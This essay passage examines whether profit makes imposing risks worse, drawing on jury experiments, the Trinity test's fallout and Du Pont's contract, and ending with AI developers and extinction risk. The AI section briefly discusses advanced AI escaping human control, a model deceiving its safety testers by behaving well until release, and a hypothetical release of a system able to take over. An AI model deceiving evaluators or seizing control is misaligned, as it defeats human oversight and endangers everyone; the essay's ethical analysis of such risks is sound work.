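The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied how jurors react when a company compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save. In his *Corporate Risk Analysis*, almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. The families had already received $800,000 in compensation, and participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages, the American term for exemplary damages.

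Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, later summarised these results together with those of a follow-up experiment on 206 people.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, because it thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount of compensation | About the same | $3.5 million |
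| Valued each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Each life saved by the safer design would have cost $4 million, so the design failed the company's test at both $800,000 and $3 million per life. But the company that put a higher value on lives faced a larger penalty. Viscusi suggests that the jurors anchored on the company's figure, which pulled their estimates towards it, and chose a larger sum to give the company a stronger incentive.

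If he is right, the increase from $3.5 million to $10 million does not show that jurors thought the second company had behaved worse. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but chose erratic dollar amounts. The share of people who want to punish a company is therefore probably a better sign of condemnation than the size of the award. In Viscusi's first study, that share did not fall when the company analysed the risk properly, but there is no sign that it rose much.

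MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, accepts his results for the sake of argument but questions his explanation. Viscusi had attributed them to hindsight bias, in which people who know that an accident happened overestimate how predictable it was. MacCoun points out that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, and that Viscusi had no evidence that the people who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. The experiment varied the company's reason for not spending the money. Some of the result might come from mistaken reasoning, but some might come from a real disagreement between economists and ordinary people about when a company deserves blame.

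The company that did no analysis thought the danger was minor, while the other calculated that its decision would probably kill about ten people and went ahead. Jurors may see the second company's conduct as closer to deliberate killing. Simons, comparing manufacturers, instead blames a company more for not bothering to find out. Both reactions are reasonable, because knowingly going ahead with a danger and not caring enough to check for one are both serious faults.

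Every defendant in these experiments was a carmaker that had saved money, and none was a public agency making the same trade-off, so the experiments did not vary profit. But the last row of the table suggests that it matters who benefits. In that case, the company said that the extra cost to consumers was too great and that other changes could save more lives for less money. Fewer people wanted to punish it, but it had also described a good safety record, which may explain the difference.

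Jurors' anger at corporate cost-benefit calculations about safety is not always a mistake. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a drunk driver hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind and six people suffered severe burns. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per vehicle. A 1973 memo by a GM engineer had put the benefit of preventing fuel fires at about $2.20 per new car, using $200,000 as the value of a life. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. Viscusi calculates that with a value of $7 million per life, the safer design would have been worth $77 per car, so GM should have moved the tank. Jurors who believed that GM undervalued lives were right, even though the jury based the size of the award on GM's advertising budget and profits.

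Viscusi thinks American carmakers stopped doing cost-benefit analyses of safety because of verdicts like this one. When GM investigated a faulty ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths, its 315-page report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Officials at safety meetings had a habit called the "GM nod", in which everyone agreed that something should happen and nobody expected to do it. Viscusi proposes that courts not allow an analysis to be used against a company if it follows federal methods and the company adopts every safety measure that passes the cost-benefit test. This protection could make cars safer even if jurors are right that a company does something worse when it knowingly trades lives for money.

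### Greed and side effects

In his best-known experiment, reported in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company who approves a new programme after hearing that it will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. A second version is the same except that the programme will help the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said that he had helped it intentionally.

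The chairman has the same attitude in both versions, so his greed cannot explain the difference, which comes from the harm or from people's disapproval of it. Knobe also told people about a lieutenant who orders his men to take a hill, knowing and not caring that some will die on the way. The lieutenant makes no money and acts on behalf of a state. Even so, 77 per cent said that he had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. When the order instead moved the soldiers out of danger, 30 per cent said that he had done so intentionally.

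People may therefore feel that a general or a minister endangers them on purpose, just as they may about a company. If we judge the company worse because it endangered us deliberately, and we think it acted deliberately partly because we already disapprove of it, our reasoning is circular.

### Beliefs about what profit does

*Anti-Profit Beliefs* (2017), by Amit Bhattacharjee, Jason Dana and Jonathan Baron, reports seven studies of how Americans think about profit. In two of them, participants tended to associate higher profits at real companies and industries with greater harm to society. In another, participants thought that imaginary organisations labelled "for-profit" did more harm than those labelled "non-profit". Participants also thought that a company could increase its long-run profits by doing more harm.

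Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that people tend to see profit as zero-sum, gained only at someone else's expense. People readily notice that a business can make money by cheating its customers, but tend to overlook that it can also do so by selling them something useful. Prompting people to think carefully about a firm's long-run incentives made their view of profit less negative, while prompting them to think about the short run did not.

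If people assume that a for-profit organisation does more harm, it is hard to get them to imagine two equally dangerous machines. Even if an experimenter says the danger is the same, they may picture the company skipping inspections. They might then condemn the company because they think it is more dangerous, and mistake this for a judgement about profit itself.

### Whether people detect a wrong or dislike profit

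Defenders of the intuition can point out that judges, juries and ordinary people all seem to treat some profitable risks as worse than others. These groups may have noticed something that philosophers find hard to explain. Defenders can also argue that people may be wrong about how much harm companies do without being wrong to condemn a company that really has enriched itself by endangering others.

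The legal rules give this argument little support, because they serve several purposes. An English judge takes back the £1 million a company saved so that it does not keep the proceeds of an offence, and the court in *Smith* made Lockheed pay partly because the company could spread the loss. Neither reason depends on the victim having a stronger complaint. The rules that seem to express blame, such as the increase for cost-cutting, also apply to public bodies. The rule on calculated profit gives the argument its strongest support, since Lord Devlin spoke of the defendant's "cynical disregard" for the victim's rights. But he also included people who wanted something other than money, so the rule covers a council that knowingly violates a resident's rights to get a piece of land cheaply.

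Evidence that people exaggerate the harm done by companies does not show that the intuition is only a bias. The exaggeration explains some of their hostility, but people can have both a good and a bad reason for the same opinion. To show that the judgement is only a bias, an experimenter would have to correct people's beliefs about the danger and find that they no longer objected to the profit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used prompts that made people's beliefs less negative, but those beliefs were about whether profit benefits society, not about whether a particular company wronged anyone.

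Jurors who distrust a company's own estimate of its risks have a better excuse for a harsher verdict. They are mistaken only if they keep that verdict after learning that the two machines are equally safe.

A better experiment would describe the electricity machine and independently vary whether a company or an agency runs it and whether the operator keeps its surplus or shares it with the people it endangers. In every version, independent inspectors would have measured the danger, and participants would give their own estimate so that researchers could check whether they believed the figure. Participants would then rate separately how bad the operator's character was and how strong a complaint a stranger abroad would have. If they rated the company's character worse but the stranger's complaint the same, the intuition would be about greed. If they thought the complaint was stronger whenever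 the operator kept the surplus, whether it was a company or an agency, they would be objecting to the uncompensated gain, and "profit" would be too narrow a name for it.

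## The Manhattan Project, a risk imposed without profit

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is about the closest historical case to the public agency's machine. A government ran and funded it, and the company that made most of its plutonium refused to profit from the work. It also exposed strangers to danger without asking them, and some of its physicists feared for a time that a bomb might kill everyone on Earth. If profit is what makes imposing such risks so objectionable, the people exposed to this one should have had a milder complaint.

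### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave, and Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the bomb started such reactions, and they heated the surrounding air enough to start more, the fire might spread around the planet. The physicist Hans Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the project's Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation.

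Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere depends on whether the air heats faster than it cools. Nuclear reactions heat the air, but its electrons give off much of the energy as light, which escapes because air is so transparent. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. Where they were uncertain, they exaggerated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns, the unit physicists use for such areas. In experiments with neutrons, the figure for nitrogen had never been much above an eighth of a barn. Even on these assumptions, they found that the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. Far larger bombs would have narrowed the margin, but the hot electrons would then have lost still more energy through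 Compton scattering.

The three physicists ended less firmly than they began, allowing a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. Because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

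The best-known figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. That limit is three times the risk of the electricity machine. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

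Bethe rejected the "three in a million" figure. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated it in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that detonating the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons. So the figure at most reflected how much doubt Compton would tolerate.

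### Whether an impossible danger can wrong anyone

If the atmosphere could not burn, everyone alive in 1945 was in the position of Jones in Steigleder's example, where Smith fires an empty pistol at him. The physicists, like Smith, should be judged by what they had reason to believe.

Bethe had checked the danger for himself, but by his account Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying for years. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was trying to reassure people about the much larger hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty. But in March 1946, when the Navy was planning to explode a bomb under water, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman complained to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a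 catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. In an article published that month, Bethe (1946) called the general concern about such chain reactions "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination.

The people who made the decision seem to have had good evidence that the danger was negligible, and weaker evidence that it was zero. None of them stood to make money from ignoring it. The argument from authority against companies still applies, because a few specialists decided among themselves how large a chance of killing everyone they would accept. The government kept the project secret, so outsiders could not check the calculation. In Germany, a similar worry did reach the head of government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

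### Fallout over New Mexico

The Trinity test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. A nuclear explosion near the ground lifts dust, which becomes radioactive and settles downwind as fallout. Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that this dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave (National Security Archive, 2024). They estimated that someone might receive about 22 roentgens, an old unit of radiation exposure, in the hours after the explosion. The official limit was 0.1 roentgens a day. Hirschfelder recalled that very few people believed them.

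General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted above all to keep it secret. When a Los Alamos doctor, James Nolan, brought him a plan for monitoring radiation and evacuating towns, Groves asked, "What's the matter with you, are you a Hearst propagandist?" An evacuation would attract the press. But Groves also worried about lawsuits, and he approved the plan after a more senior medical officer, Stafford Warren, intervened. The prospect of liability therefore influenced a general somewhat as it should influence a company. The Army stationed about 140 soldiers near the site with vehicles, food and shelter for 450 people. The monitoring was also meant to give the government evidence in case anyone sued.

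Nolan's plan assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a recommendation to evacuate people if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit. The monitors concentrated on radiation from outside the body, not on dust that people might breathe in or swallow. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) quotes Oppenheimer's assurance, about three weeks before the test, that no community would receive a serious dose even on the most extreme assumptions.

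The cloud moved northeast. Monitors nearly ordered an evacuation, but the readings fell and they let people stay. Warren told Groves a few days later that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wrote more frankly to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape," and added that a steady wind would have killed many people. In one canyon, the monitors had found a total of 230 roentgens.

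The Ratliffs, two grandparents and their grandson, lived near that canyon, but the planners had overlooked them. Louis Hempelmann, the head of health at Los Alamos, estimated that they received 47 roentgens in two weeks, about 34 times the allowable amount. That is still less than 60 roentgens, so the plan might well have left them at home even if the planners had known about them. Rain on the night after the test carried fallout into their drinking water. Mr Ratliff remembered that the ground and the fence posts had looked frosted for several days. Los Alamos staff visited several times and sampled the water, but apparently never told the family that it might harm them. The Army bought 75 of the most badly burned cattle in the area. Years later, Hempelmann said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but nobody could prove it, "So we just assumed we got away with it."

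### Compensation after eighty years

Researchers at the National Cancer Institute have estimated that fallout from the Trinity test could account for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all their cancers. So most people downwind who developed cancer would have developed it anyway, and hardly anyone could prove that the test caused their illness.

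In 1990, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act for people who fell ill after exposure to radiation from the nuclear weapons programme. It left out the people downwind of Trinity, although 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties had received more fallout than some places it covered. Claims closed in June 2024. In July 2025, a large budget law revived the Act and included Trinity's victims for the first time, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). The Act now offers them a single payment of $100,000, according to Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information*. Silversmith notes that claimants do not have to prove that the radiation caused their illness.

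The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that it had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible people, who also include uranium workers. By then it had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). The department calls the payments "partial restitution". Tina Cordova, who founded a group for people downwind of Trinity, says in Albuquerque Journal's *As Trinity test anniversary looms, downwinders grateful for big political win* that the government has never assessed the damage. Someone who was 20 at the time of the test would have been 100 when the law changed, so many payments will go to relatives of the people who fell ill.

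### Du Pont's one-dollar fee

The plutonium in the Trinity bomb came from reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which the chemical company Du Pont built and ran for the government. Du Pont did not want the job. Critics had called it a war profiteer for making gunpowder in the First World War, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), President Roosevelt had to telephone the company's president to persuade him.

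Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025) reproduces the part of Groves's memoir that describes the terms. Du Pont asked for no profit and no patent rights, and the government paid its costs. For legal reasons the contract had to include a fee, so the parties agreed on one dollar. The government paid the dollar soon after Japan's defeat, but the contract had not run its full term, and its auditors made Du Pont return 33 cents. (Time, reporting on the company's next contract, gives a different date and says that Du Pont waited years for its dollar.)

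The government also accepted responsibility for any damage. Groves explained that no group of insurers could have covered the unusual hazards even if he had told them everything. Nobody knew what might go wrong, how likely it was, when the effects would appear, how long they would last, or how much a catastrophe would cost. He was thinking of the workers who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War and fell ill years later. Du Pont controlled a special fund for smaller claims, and the government had to approve each payment. Roosevelt initialled a letter setting out the arrangement.

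Du Pont kept no gains and faced almost no losses, so it had little financial reason either to skimp on safety or to be careful. The government paid for thicker shielding, so it cost Du Pont's shareholders nothing, but an accident would also have cost them little. The company's main pressures were its deadline and its reputation.

Reputation is also worth money. When Du Pont agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms, Time reported that the company feared the label "merchant of death" and was facing three antitrust suits. Not everyone in the project worked for nothing, either. The Belgian mining company Union Minière sold the project thousands of tons of uranium ore, the first of it at $1.60 a pound.

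If Du Pont had charged an ordinary fee, say 5 per cent of the $350 million that Hanford cost, or $17.5 million, its reactors would have been just as dangerous to the people who lived nearby. Under the benefit-and-burden principle, those people might have had a claim on some of the fee if nobody else would compensate them. But the government had already taken on the duty to compensate them, so most of their complaint would have been against it.

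### The dispute over Fermi's patent

Several of the project's physicists did ask for money. In 1934, Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had found that neutrons trigger nuclear reactions far more effectively after hydrogen-rich material has slowed them down, and they patented the process. The first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, depended on it. During the war, the government took over new inventions, paying Fermi a symbolic dollar, but promised to pay later for the use of older patents.

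*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes how long the inventors waited for payment. In October 1945, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, agreed with their business agent on about $900,000, but no payment followed. In 1950, the agent and his lawyer sued for $10 million as a bargaining tactic, to Fermi's dismay. Soon afterwards Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, fled to the Soviet Union, and the group lost most of its bargaining power. The government settled for $300,000 in 1953, which left each inventor with around $28,000 after tax.

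One of their colleagues, Luis Alvarez, told the inventor Emilio Segrè that the claim was extremely improper because the United States had taken them in. Like the charge of war profiteering, this objection was about how people should behave towards a country that needed them or had sheltered them, and it had little to do with the people downwind. The Ratliffs' water would have contained just as much fallout if Fermi had given away his $28,000.

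People living downwind do have a complaint about the order in which people were paid. The Army bought the burned cattle almost at once, the inventors waited eight years for their settlement, and New Mexicans who developed cancer waited eighty years for the right to apply for compensation. The government had found ways to pay for cattle and inventions, and nobody's profit prevented it from paying for illness.

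### Private reactors with a public guarantee

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. Insurers were still unwilling to cover the worst accidents, for much the same reasons Groves had given. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor had to buy as much insurance as the market would sell, then about $60 million. The government would pay up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion in property damage, so the Act covered 8 per cent of that.

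| | Profit for the operator | Who would pay for a major accident | What the neighbours knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du Pont at Hanford | One dollar | The government | Nothing until August 1945 |
| The Trinity test | None | Nobody, for New Mexicans, until 2025 | Nothing until August 1945 |
| A private reactor under the 1957 Act | Whatever the owners could earn | Insurers, then the government, up to $560 million | That there was a reactor, and what the law promised |

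Du Pont and the reactor owners received similar protection from liability, but only the owners could profit from the work it covered. Private gain does seem to make matters worse in this case. A family living beside a reactor in 1957 could ask why the owners should keep their profits after an accident while damage above the Price-Anderson Act's $560 million cap went uncompensated. Du Pont's neighbours could not have made this complaint, because Du Pont made no profit from the project. The cap also weakened the owners' reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than $560 million.

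The people living near the reactor knew it was there, their representatives had debated it, and the law set aside a large sum for them before anything went wrong. The Ratliffs, who lived near Trinity, had none of these protections, although nobody had profited from the bomb that contaminated their land.

### What the missing profit changed for the people exposed

The absence of profit removed one possible reason for taking risks. No shareholder gained from the test site's location, and no manager earned a bonus for ignoring Hirschfelder and Magee. The people who lived downwind could not say that someone had endangered them to get rich, or point to profits that should have gone to them.

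The absence of a profit motive left other faults in place. The planners were in a hurry, doubted an unwelcome forecast, set their own safety limits and told the people at risk nothing. A company might have done all this to protect a product launch, and the Ratliffs would have received the same dose. They might have found it easier to win compensation from a company, which could not have classified the evidence. The doctors who checked on the Ratliffs worked for the government that had overexposed them.

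We can imagine a contractor running the same test for a $10 million fee, on the same day and with the same secrecy and presidential approval. If the government refused to pay the Ratliffs, they would have a claim against the contractor for some of the fee, and the contractor would commit a further wrong by keeping the money while they went unpaid. But that wrong would be small compared with the wrong of leaving them in the fallout and saying nothing, which is the same in both cases.

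Profit made even less difference to people exposed to the supposed risk that the atmosphere would ignite. If it had, there would have been no fee left to share. Before the test, they would have wanted independent physicists to check the calculations, and a contractor's refusal of its fee would not have given them that check.

### What the war aim justified

Defenders of the project can say that it served a far better purpose than profit. In 1942, the physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Germany had mostly given up trying by then, but the physicists did not know that, and preventing a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a strong reason to expose some ranchers to fallout. The ranchers shared that reason. Even a fisherman in Peru had some interest in Hitler's defeat, though he had none in an American company's profits.

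Compton thought that even winning the war could not justify every risk. According to Buck, he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. If he was right, the war could justify endangering a few thousand people, but hardly a real chance of killing everyone.

In May 1945 the Los Alamos scientists rehearsed for the first atomic test by blowing up 100 tons of TNT in the desert. Germany had surrendered about nine hours earlier, so by the time of the test itself, ten weeks later, the race against Hitler was over. The war with Japan was still killing people in China, Burma, Borneo and the Philippines, and a weapon that might end it sooner could still justify some danger to civilians at home. How much danger it could justify depends on whether the bomb was needed to bring about a surrender, which historians still dispute.

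The date of the test needed its own justification. Carr writes that officials wanted President Truman to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which was just beginning. A briefing before the test had recommended a wind blowing south, away from the towns, but the cloud went northeast. A stronger negotiating position may have benefited Americans, and perhaps it helped to end the war. But as a reason not to wait for better weather, it resembles a company's wish to launch before a rival does.

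Secrecy was a weaker reason for not evacuating people before the test than Groves supposed. The project had already written a press release to explain an evacuation, saying that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had exploded and that people had to leave for 24 hours. Soldiers could have used a similar story to move the nearest families before the test without mentioning a bomb. That might have attracted some attention, but the planners were prepared to accept it afterwards if radiation readings rose high enough.

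The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August made the existence of the bomb public. Hempelmann visited the Ratliffs again on 11 November, three months after Japan surrendered, and Mr Ratliff then described the frosted ground and fence posts. Telling him what the frost was, and that it might have got into his water, would not have harmed the war effort.

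## Private AI developers compared with a state programme

Some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could escape human control and kill everyone, much as some of the Manhattan Project's physicists feared that a bomb might. The Manhattan Project was a state programme, whereas private companies are taking the risk with AI. Their leaders have described the risk in public, and their owners stand to make a great deal of money if nothing goes wrong. If private profit makes it worse to impose a catastrophic risk, we should expect that to be true of AI.

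### A taxi driver who asks first

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family whose taxi reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone, so the family says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a new model, GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh a benefit against the risk of a disaster, in his case an AI that takes control of the world and perhaps kills everyone.

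Häggström thinks the differences between the cases only strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. The family knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. A useful product is worth far more than five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake rather than four. The driver also asked the family first, whereas Altman has not asked the people he would put at risk.

Häggström's example does not mention money, and adding a profit motive changes little. If the driver jumped the gap without asking, the family would be furious whether he wanted to fit in another fare or just hated waiting.

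Häggström regards the Trinity test as the one striking precedent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found it very unlikely that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere but called for further work. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but it released the model despite also concluding that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

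The parallel is looser than Häggström suggests. The three physicists wrote their report a year after Trinity, so nobody set off the first bomb in defiance of it, although Teller thought the evidence had been weaker at the time of the test. Their question also had a permanent answer, because air does not become more flammable. OpenAI's reassurance is "not yet", which it has to renew for every more capable model.

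The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against allowing that much risk for each release. If every new model had an independent 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the 35th release (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). He thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything.

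He doubts that their current safety tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers everything users will ask of a model, and a model clever enough to deceive its testers might behave well until they release it. The testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe.

Häggström accepts Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would stop all large projects. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An American election of that kind would still leave out about 96 per cent of the people exposed to the risk, and Häggström wants binding international agreements to come after American regulation.

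Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* predicts that the public would vote to end the whole effort. Its evidence includes a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent felt more excited than concerned. But people can worry about a technology without wanting to abolish it, and many worried people use AI every day. The survey also doesn't show that the public has given companies a mandate.

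### Why leaders who name the danger go on

Company leaders cannot claim to be unaware of the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Both men signed a public statement on extinction risk that May, as did Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. Compton supposedly set a limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb, and Amodei's lower figure is more than 30,000 times that. Amodei's estimate is a personal judgement and covers everyone's work on AI, but anyone who believes it needs a strong justification for developing AI.

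Häggström offers four explanations for why such people carry on. They may think that someone else will build the technology if they don't, or that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first. Their companies may have a macho confidence that they can handle the danger, and the market rewards them in the short term. He thinks all four play a part, but stresses that explaining what people do does not excuse it.

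Of these factors, only the market reward involves profit. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, but it did have a rival to beat and overconfident planners. Profit may still strengthen the other beliefs, because someone who will become a billionaire if his company wins has a motive to think it obvious that it should win. Häggström thinks that market incentives, combined with the belief that others will go ahead anyway, lead companies to behave like players who always cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both end up worse off if both cheat.

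Some critics object to the profit motive itself. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to the extinction statement by warning against people who want to make money from bringing us fire and also expect us to trust them to put it out. This conflict of interest is a reason not to let companies judge their own safety, and independent inspectors would address much of the objection.

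Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives captured both companies, even though their founders had feared what unrestrained companies would do with AI and had presented their own laboratories as the trustworthy alternative. If so, a founder's good intentions are weak protection, which matters to anyone who would rather have AI built by a well-meaning founder than a greedy one.

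The Truthdig essay includes a thought experiment about how we would react if a fertiliser company announced that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely stop the company. But they would also stop a charity or a foreign government doing the same, so the example is more an objection to the danger and the lack of permission than to the profit.

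The essay's complaint that AI companies are exploiting everything on the internet for profit is more specific. The electricity company hardly uses the people it endangers, whereas AI companies train their models on text that other people wrote. A novelist whose books helped train a model may get nothing from it and face whatever danger it creates. Her complaint about the books is separate from her complaint about the danger, since the developer could have paid her and built an equally dangerous model. But the developer needed her work, and someone who profits from her work has less excuse for ignoring her safety.

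### Risking extinction for an ideal

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that some AI staff might risk humanity's survival for moral reasons. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it. If AIs could be conscious and feel far more pleasure than people do, a universe full of them might contain more well-being than one with humans. In the essay's example, the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but a utilitarian who thinks AIs would rule better might still release a system able to take over, accepting some risk of human extinction.

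The essay's numbers come from the researcher Andrew Critch, whose impression is that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and that another 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Much of the essay's other evidence concerns who at the companies has shared a house with, or married, someone prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These ties are little evidence of what anyone would do, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

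The imagined utilitarian is nevertheless a useful test, because his motive is neither profit nor a public purpose. He perhaps gives up a salary, and he acts for the good of others as he sees it. The people he puts at risk would probably have at least as strong a complaint against him as against a company selling subscriptions. He has overridden their vote and exposed them to a risk of death for the sake of beings who don't exist yet, whereas a company that hopes to sell them something has a reason to keep them alive.

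### Who owns and who controls the companies

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so people exposed to the risk cannot sue to enforce it unless they own shares.

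OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a subsidiary with capped profits in 2019. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Altman wrote in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025.

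| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | Seven founders with about 240 million shares each, staff, partners such as Amazon and Google, and the public |
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation | A trust chooses the majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest |
| What it has set aside for the public | The Foundation's stake, with $25 billion promised for health and for protection against AI's dangers | A fund with 5% of the shares, and the founders' pledge to give away 80% of theirs |

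According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can appoint and replace every director of the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, says the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. But the Foundation owns a quarter of the company. If delaying a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation's stake, worth $130 billion in 2025, would lose about $13 billion. A charity that receives the gains and also decides which risks to take still has a temptation to take risks.

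Critics also think the charity received too little. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the non-profit with more than half the shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. The Foundation received its shares only in October, so the ratio may improve.

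Anthropic separates control from financial gain more sharply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share that has no economic value but lets it elect most of the board. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders jointly hold another share that also pays nothing and carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

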